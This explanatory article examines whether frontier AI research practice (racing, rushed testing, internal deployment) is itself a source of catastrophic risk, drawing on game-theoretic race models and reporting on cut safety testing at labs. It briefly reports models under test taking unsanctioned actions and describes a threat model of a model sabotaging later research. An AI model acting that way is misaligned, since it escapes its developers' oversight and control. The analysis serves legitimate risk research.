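# Whether AI research practice is itself a source of catastrophic risk

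## What it means to call AI research practice a hazard

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing computer systems that perform tasks for which people use intelligence. Writers on AI policy use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general models. Most discussion of AI's dangers concerns what those models might do, or what someone might do with them. But some researchers, company leaders and economists argue that the ordinary way of doing AI research, with its rewards, rivalry, experiments and speed, can lead to catastrophe whichever model or company is involved. Their opponents answer that the danger lies in particular systems and their uses, and that research is how people learn to make AI safe.

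Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, up to human extinction. This broad definition covers two categories that Grey and Segerie (2025) separate in *The AI Risk Spectrum*: catastrophic risks, which threaten roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential risks, from which humanity could never recover.

The argument made the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. The Business Journal (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies are more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that they "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, and "self-improving"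 means that AI systems do the research that leads to more capable AI systems. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* made much the same complaint about the leading companies. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) gave the usual explanation for why companies carry on, which is that they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors.

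Coxon has seen the work from inside, which gives the resignation statement some weight. But the statement is a judgement on the whole situation and doesn't specify which part of the research does the damage, or how.

### What research practice covers

Research begins with a choice of problem. A laboratory can assign its staff to make models more capable or to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts the ratio at about fifty papers on general capabilities for every paper on safety. The developer then trains a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves. Often they also use the model inside the company to write code or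 run experiments before the public has access, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the developer may publish a paper, sell access to the model, or release open weights that anyone can download and run.

Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy setting out which safeguards different capabilities or risks require. In February 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, listed such policies from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

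Many of these policies concentrate on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why that can be too late. Unlike a car awaiting a crash test, a powerful model on a company's own servers might endanger people outside the company, because thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue a goal nobody intended and sabotage later research. Even if the developer stops using the model, the weights can still be stolen. METR's argument was largely about what could happen, but by the summer of 2026 models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

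### Three readings of the claim

People who call AI research dangerous may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

People who call AI research practice a hazard may mean that research can do harm directly, through an experiment, a training run or internal use, with no product on the market. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small case from OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses, and during a code cleanup they flipped the sign of the reward by mistake, so training favoured exactly what it should have discouraged. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues report no damage beyond the text itself. The case matters because a faulty routine edit and an unattended run could just as easily have involved a far more capable model.

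People who call AI research practice a hazard may instead mean that it makes later harm from AI systems more likely, whether through a product or its misuse. Grey and Segerie call such influences "risk amplifiers" and count race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference among them. An amplifier does no harm on its own, but it raises the chance that a model is misused or that a badly aligned one reaches the public.

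Calling AI research practice a hazard can also mean that the pace of the whole field is dangerous, even if every project in it is careful. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes the economic argument that a laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, so it goes faster than would be best for everyone.

Direct harm and the pace of research call for different evidence and different remedies. A laboratory accident is good evidence of direct harm but almost no evidence about pace. A company could run its experiments flawlessly, release only well-tested models, and still help push the field faster than anyone can work out how to control the results. Laboratories could also be careless in a field that moves slowly. Better containment would help with the sign error but would not slow the field.

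### Accident, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for risks that arise from a situation comes largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that someone uses AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step of a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added structural risk, which comes from the situation in which people build and use a technology.

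People who worry about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people who worry about accidents want a more patient or more competent engineer. Both expect the danger to drop if one agent behaves differently. People who take the structural view assume that in many situations the danger would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

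Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash itself was an accident, but the reasons behind it were commercial and personal.

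AI can change the structural conditions in which people act. For instance, better surveillance could make a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, giving that country a reason to fire first in a crisis. Existing conditions can also change how people build AI, as they did at Uber. The claim about research practice mostly concerns this second effect.

Critics have found the scheme untidy. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that limiting the category to risks with especially important structural causes would leave its boundaries vague. A discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* raised negligence, which is unintentional but more blameworthy than "accident" suggests. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was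 in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His warning is fair, because the engineers at Uber were under pressure but also switched off a brake. An explanation should include both facts, and competitive pressure can help explain a company's conduct without excusing it.

### The replacement test

A risk is independent of any single system if it would remain when a different model or company followed the same practice. A flaw in one company's server doesn't qualify, because it would disappear if another company took that company's place.

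Andrew Critch worked out the idea most fully in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different moments, but the group still arrives. Critch then tells a story in which companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold back lose business, and eventually a web of automated companies runs beyond human control and uses up what people need to live. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. All three versions end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies may not be enough.

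The stories are invented, and an author can always make the endings agree, so they illustrate the idea but do not confirm it. Critch also says that work on individual agents remains valuable and arguably necessary.

In real cases, the test often gives only a partial answer. A better vision system in the Uber car would have changed nothing, because the car detected the victim in time. Replacing Uber with a rival company would have removed only part of the risk, since every firm in that market wanted a smooth demonstration, but the threat to close the unit was specific to Uber.

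The test can also fail to separate risks caused by research practice from risks caused by the technology. Suppose that every large model, whoever trained it, tended to deceive its testers. Swapping one model for another would leave the risk in place, yet the cause might lie in the technology, in which case even the most careful laboratory would face it. We therefore also need to ask whether the risk would fall if the practice changed and the technology stayed the same. The sign error counts as a hazard of practice on both tests, because any model could have suffered it and a person watching the run could have stopped it.

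### Where the race and the organisation fit

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk by its immediate cause into four sources. The last column below applies their scheme to research.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Where research practice comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | A laboratory builds or publishes an ability that others turn to harm |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rivalry gives developers a reason to train and deploy too early |
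| Organisational risks | Accidental | Bugs, leaks and ignored warnings inside the laboratory |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the system | Haste leaves less time to learn how to control a model |

A race is a contest in which developers gain from being first and so have reason to give up safety for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues think failing to stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. In their military example, leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back may accept a 10% chance of human extinction if they go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

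Organisational risk can exist without competition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that disasters such as Chernobyl happened where competitive pressure was low. They suspect that AI laboratories may have inherited their habits from universities, where researchers "publish or perish", and from start-ups, where they "move fast and break things". Those habits would remain even if all competition in AI ended. The claim that research practice is hazardous is therefore broader than the claim that racing is hazardous, though people often treat the two as one.

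One source of risk can also lead to another. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on security, and a model might then leak to someone who uses it to cause a disaster. That disaster belongs in three rows of the table, so it is hard to say how much risk "the race" accounts for. Grey and Segerie avoid the problem by treating the race as an amplifier of other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, makes "competitive dynamics" a separate category, yet defines it by the increased risk that developers release unsafe and error-prone systems. Either approach can work, but adding a figure for the race to a figure for misuse would count the leaked model twice.

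### How small risks add up

A field can be dangerous even if each project in it looks fairly safe. Suppose twenty laboratories each run a project with a 1% chance of ending in disaster, and suppose the projects are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each comes through safely with probability 0.99, and all twenty do so with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.818. The chance of at least one disaster is

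1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.182,

about 18%. Every laboratory can truthfully describe its own project as 99% safe. The 1% is only there to make the sum work; nobody has measured such a figure.

If one laboratory halves its risk, the total falls from 18.2% to 17.8%. If it abandons its project, the total falls to 17.4%. If all twenty halve their risk, it falls to 9.5%. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe say about single agents, and it holds whenever there are many laboratories, even if they are not rivals. The total alone proves little about research practice, though, because one reckless project with an 18% chance of disaster, alongside nineteen harmless ones, gives nearly the same result. In that case, the remedy is to stop the reckless project.

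Decisions to publish can add up in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a team that releases the weights of a biology model because it expects the benefits to outweigh the danger. If many teams could release such a model, the least cautious one decides for everybody, and the chance that one of them misjudges grows with the number of teams.

A flaw in one AI project is likely to turn up in others, because developers build new models on their old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. Suppose each of twenty projects has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 20% if no two projects can fail together, but 1% if they all fail together or not at all. A tendency to fail together therefore makes a disaster less likely when each project's risk stays the same. It also makes a disaster worse, because the failure happens everywhere at once and leaves no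 unaffected laboratory to help.

A shared practice can also link the projects' risks when it is uncertain how good the practice is. Suppose the field's common methods are equally likely to be sound, with a risk of 0.1% per project, or poor, with a risk of 1.9%. The average is still 1%. The chance of at least one disaster among twenty projects is about 2% if the methods are sound and 32% if they are poor, or 17% overall. That is slightly below the 18% for twenty independent projects with a known risk of 1% each, but nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the methods are poor. Improving the shared methods would therefore reduce the risk far more than perfecting any one laboratory.

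All these calculations assume that each project's risk is unaffected by the others. The argument about pace contradicts that assumption. If one laboratory's speed pushes the rest to hurry, a twenty-first project adds its own 1% risk and also makes the other twenty more dangerous.

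## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of a race between developers, in which each developer decides how careful to be while its rivals face the same decision. Most of the quantities are guesses, so the models can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they do show what has to be true for competition to make developers careless. Different models give conflicting answers to some large questions, including whether extra competitors increase the risk.

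### Winning by skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and most later models refer back to it. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

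Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and sets its safety at 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.3. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.8 cuts its safety to 0.3 and scores 0.5. The weaker team wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

How much safety a team will give up to win depends on how much it minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

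Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team shaves a small amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But among n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

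s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. So does a small μ, because teams of nearly equal ability can get ahead only by skimping.

Oddly, the risk of disaster in the model can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of a margin to discourage the runner-up, so it can be safe when far ahead but becomes reckless when the race is close.

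One exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is mild and μ is small. For two teams with enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% with public knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 50% with ignorance. Another exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

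In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth to assume that developers knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is harder to believe now that frontier developers publish their models' scores on the same tests.

### A worked contest

A simpler contest, invented here for illustration, keeps the trade-off between speed and safety but makes the firms equally able. Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. It wins with probability x divided by the total of all the firms' shares, and its system is safe with probability 1 − x. A safe win pays 1, a rival's safe win pays b, and a disaster pays 0. (So b does the work of 1 − e in the older model.)

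If every other firm chooses y, a firm that chooses x can expect

[x(1 − x) + b(n − 1)y(1 − y)] / [x + (n − 1)y].

Its best choice is where a small change in x makes no difference, which requires

(1 − 2x)[x + (n − 1)y] = x(1 − x) + b(n − 1)y(1 − y).

The firms are alike, so in equilibrium y = x. Substituting and dividing by x leaves n(1 − 2x) = (1 − x)[1 + b(n − 1)], and therefore

x = (1 − b)(n − 1) / [n + (1 − b)(n − 1)].

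Since all the firms choose the same x, x is also the chance of disaster. With b = 0, the risk is 33% for two firms and 44% for five. With b = 0.5, it is 20% for two and 29% for five. More firms mean more risk because a firm suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with five firms it will probably lose.

Both firms would be better off if they slowed down together. If each cut the share of its resources spent on speed from a third to 1%, each would still win half the time, but the risk would fall from 33% to 1%. The contest has no penalty for delay, however, so it understates what firms would lose by slowing down in practice.

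A promise can help if rivals believe it. Suppose b = 0 and one of the two firms binds itself to 25%. Its rival's best reply is then about 31%, the risk of disaster falls to 28%, and the first firm's expected payoff rises very slightly, from 0.333 to 0.335.

### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice more fully. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put more of the total into speed, and doom becomes more likely once one of them reaches AGI.

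They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for whoever achieves it. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that firms race because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part.

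A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, for illustration, that any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and a 40% chance of earning the winner 100 and the other firms nothing. The expected value is then 40 − 60 = −20 for the winner and −60 for each loser, so a firm that is sure somebody will build AGI would rather build it first. All the firms would be better off at zero, with no AGI, but none of them can bring that about alone.

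Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical market size. In a market with few firms, each has a prize worth protecting, and extra money lets it spend more on both safety and capability. Above the critical size, extra money raises the risk of doom, probably because firms there race mainly out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first. When every firm has more money, rivals can get there sooner, so holding back becomes less attractive and firms spend the extra money on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggested combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

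A year earlier, one of the three had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in competition, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk of catastrophe is highest with two players. If the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and greater strength helps only moderately, Polborn's formula gives a risk of about 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. If strength nearly decides the contest, the risk is 42% with two players and 32% with five.

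The disagreement arises partly from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In the worked contest, only the winner can. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player endangers everyone, whether or not it wins. A player's own carelessness can therefore kill it however many rivals it has, but with more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to bring victory. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the truth for accidents during training or internal deployment, which can happen before anyone has won. But in the model, all players also share the same unknown danger point, so an additional player brings no separate chance of an accident, which is hard to believe of laboratories that each run their own experiments.

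Polborn's figures also describe the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player who holds back while the others don't gives up a chance of winning and prevents nothing. The players can settle on a given level of restraint only if the most reckless player, the one that values victory most, accepts it.

Gan estimates the length and risk of a race among three laboratories, from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. When one rule sets the same pace for all three, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. Gan divides this difference in risk between two causes, the prize for being early and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. Removing the prize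 first cuts the risk to 12%. Making each laboratory count all the danger it adds, while leaving the prize in place, cuts the risk to 33%. The prize therefore accounts for 91% or 39% of the difference, depending on which cause is removed first, and Gan averages the two to 65%.

Gan took the scenario's figures of 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't be evidence that laboratories race this hard. Its more useful finding is that impatience and shared danger alone fall far short of explaining such a fast race; laboratories would also have to care a great deal about who wins.

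Gan is less hopeful about promises of caution than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible one. In Gan's model, when one of several evenly matched laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is large compared with what a laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

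People often hope that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would frighten developers into caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Tan compares the payoff of the player who deploys AGI first with that of the player who comes second:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the value. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Leading becomes the better choice once V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment is worthwhile in expectation only if V reaches [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the gap between the two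 thresholds the "suicide region".

For example, let I be 10, D 200, π 0.8 and S zero. A player will deploy to forestall its rival once AGI is worth 12.5, but without a rival it would deploy only once AGI was worth 62.5. If a warning shot convinces everyone that D is really 400, the threshold without a rival rises to 112.5, while the threshold for forestalling a rival stays at 12.5. The warning can even speed up deployment, because a player who believes that its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with D.

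The algebra is right, but the result depends a lot on how few choices the players have. Each can only go first or second, with equally dangerous systems, and each assumes that the rival will deploy. If firms can choose how safe to be, the size of the disaster matters again. If a disaster in the worked contest is worth −1 instead of 0, the risk with two firms and b = 0 drops from 33% to 20%. Developers might also learn from a warning shot that their systems are less safe than they thought, which in Tan's formula makes them wait. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for forestalling a rival doubles to 25. So Tan's result fits the last days of a race better than the earlier years.

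Biological weapons also offer a hopeful precedent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* reports the argument that countries have rarely used them, despite a weak treaty, partly because they are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. Tan would reply that a country protects itself by not using biological weapons, but holding back from AGI protects nobody if a rival goes ahead.

Tan proposes making the leader pay a cost that the follower doesn't. A developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, or 400 in the example, to make the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe and offers the rule as a target for smaller disasters, adding that even a partial deposit would help.

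The figure is doubtful because Tan describes a developer losing the money whenever it deploys without a certificate, but in the equation the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always means losing the money, the sum needed is 2(1 − π)D, which is 80 in the example.

Sharing the prize reduces how much a developer loses by coming second. In the example, the two players are as cautious as is best for them jointly if the follower is guaranteed about 44% of the value. A "windfall clause", under which the winner would share extraordinary profits, is one way to share the prize, and it resembles raising b in the worked contest.

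### Does safety cost speed?

All these models assume that safety and speed compete for the same money, people or time. *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the trade-off "inherent", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumes that higher safety standards are costly and slow a firm down.

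Some precautions slow a developer down, such as delaying a release for another month of tests. Other safety work pays for itself. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do damage and easier to sell, so a firm would want one even if it cared only about sales. Theories that treat AI development as a race apply to precautions that bring in no revenue and either take time or make the product look worse. One example is the emergency brake that Uber's engineers switched off in its self-driving test cars.

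Making AI safer to develop doesn't remove the problem, because firms can respond by moving faster. In the worked contest, suppose a discovery halves the danger that goes with any given x. Two firms with b = 0 will then double their speed, from a third of their resources to two thirds, and the risk will return to 33%. Firms in Gan's model react the same way but less strongly. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

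Forcing firms to spend more on safety provokes the same reaction. If a rule makes every laboratory in Gan's model devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the racing laboratories put all the rest into research, and the risk is still 54%. If they devoted the same share to safety but kept to a common pace, the risk would be 4%. Safety research still reduces the danger in these examples, but by less than an engineer might expect from looking at one laboratory.

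### Do firms know the odds?

In most of these models, the players know exactly how likely a disaster is, but real developers don't. Polborn's history of the atomic bomb suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. The first hydrogen bomb test that Polborn describes, for example, yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated, because their model wrongly treated lithium-7, one of the fuel's isotopes, as nearly inert.

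In the worked contest, if two firms think the danger is half what it really is, each puts two thirds of its resources into speed. They believe the risk is 33%, but it is actually 67%. Mistakes may not cancel out across firms, because a firm that underestimates the danger moves faster and is more likely to win.

Overestimating the danger has a milder effect in the same contest, since it makes firms slower than necessary. But a firm that thinks only its rivals are dangerous has Tan's extra reason to hurry, and every firm can believe this about the others at once.

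### Prisoner's dilemma or shared interest?

People who think the race can't be stopped often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The race could instead be what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player prefers to race if its rival races but to hold back if its rival holds back. Mutual restraint would then require trust but not punishment, because neither side would gain by breaking it.

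The contest in the worked example can be either. Suppose each of two firms must choose between "racing", which means putting a third of its resources into speed, and "restraint", which means putting in 1%. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| What the two firms do | Rival's safe win worth nothing (b = 0) | Rival's safe win worth half (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.74 |
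| This firm races, its rival holds back | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| This firm holds back, its rival races | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Both race | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With b = 0, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 0.5, a firm whose rival holds back gets 0.74 if it also holds back and 0.66 if it races, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable.

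The stability depends on firms having only two options. If they can choose any share, a firm facing a restrained rival does best by raising its share to about 6%, which increases its payoff to 0.88 even with b = 0.5. A clear pause may therefore be easier to keep than a general promise to be careful, provided rivals can see the difference.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as central to the case for racing. It argues that racing raises various risks, may bring smaller benefits than it appears to, and makes opponents more likely to race. These points, along with the alternatives to racing, suggest that racing is not in a player's own interest. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also rejects the label, and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety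 treaty "fanciful".

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, whose work Tan summarises, find that in their two-player model, cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side has to treat the other's acceleration as given.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, so each can react to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The paper summarises the danger of racing in one number, the effective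 hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot stay at the safe pace indefinitely. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, the firms may settle into either racing or staying at the safe pace.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but a leader who slows down alone may regret it. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the rival never stops racing. The leader gets 0.3396 from waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing again, and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races at once.

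In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier, the reverse of Tan's result. A firm that advances no faster than safety does runs no risk as long as its rival does the same, so it has something to lose by racing. Restraint is also easier when firms are more patient and safety progresses faster. The threat of a permanent race can also keep both firms at the safe pace, if each is ready to race forever once either exceeds it.

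Public statements by company leaders give some evidence of which game they think they are playing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If the two executives meant what they said, they were describing an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to pause if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race even if the others paused. But their statements don't commit them to pausing, and a company that planned to race would have every reason to give the same answer.

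### What rivals can see of each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rose when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. This finding is compatible with the idea that restraint depends on trust, because the older model and the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* involve different kinds of knowledge. Teams in the older model learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once, so they cannot respond to each other's choices. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can see whether a rival has sped up and can then speed up too. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy about capabilities could get in the way of trust.

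Models in internal deployment are harder to inspect than released ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay a firm can break away unseen and build up a lead, which becomes more tempting the longer the delay lasts. In the middle range of danger, where firms might either race or pace, they can sustain pacing if the delay is short but not if it is long.

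Tan expects good monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a developer that knows its rival is years away can wait. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would share the prize to remove that incentive. Gan considers more extreme openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and laboratories would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so the incentive to race would partly return.

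*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop permanently but can't be sure whether their rivals have stopped. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop at a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Firms always race to ruin when they strongly suspect that their rival is "crazy" and will never stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or never stop, and better monitoring can do harm before it does good. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon that its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it does, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster.

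## What competition has done inside AI companies

The race models predict that a developer under pressure will cut precautions that take time and earn nothing. Inside a company, that pressure acts through ordinary decisions. When a rival's launch brings a release date forward, managers move people and computing power to the product, and the testers get whatever days are left. Testing is especially vulnerable because much of it can't start until a model is nearly finished, so if training overruns, the company has to delay the launch or shorten the tests. Journalists, outside graders and employees have documented short tests, softened rules and unhappy staff. The evidence about why managers made these choices is much weaker.

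### Less time for testing

OpenAI gave GPT-4 six months of safety testing in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, adds that the tests had become less thorough and OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and says, citing the sources, that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

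All three articles summarise the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The contrast between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change. A company can automate tests that its staff once ran by hand, and a model that builds on a familiar predecessor may need fewer tests. But neither explains why people involved in the testing thought it had become less thorough.

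Newer evidence is more favorable to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wide range of tests and uses a variety of outside testers. Broad testing can still be rushed, though. The graders also found large gaps at every company. None had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These trials measure how much more people can do with the model's help than without it, for instance in planning an attack. Almost no company had allowed an independent review of its safety evaluations.

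Companies sometimes release a model that differs slightly from the one they tested. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary published with the model. Small changes may well be harmless, but the company itself judged that these were small.

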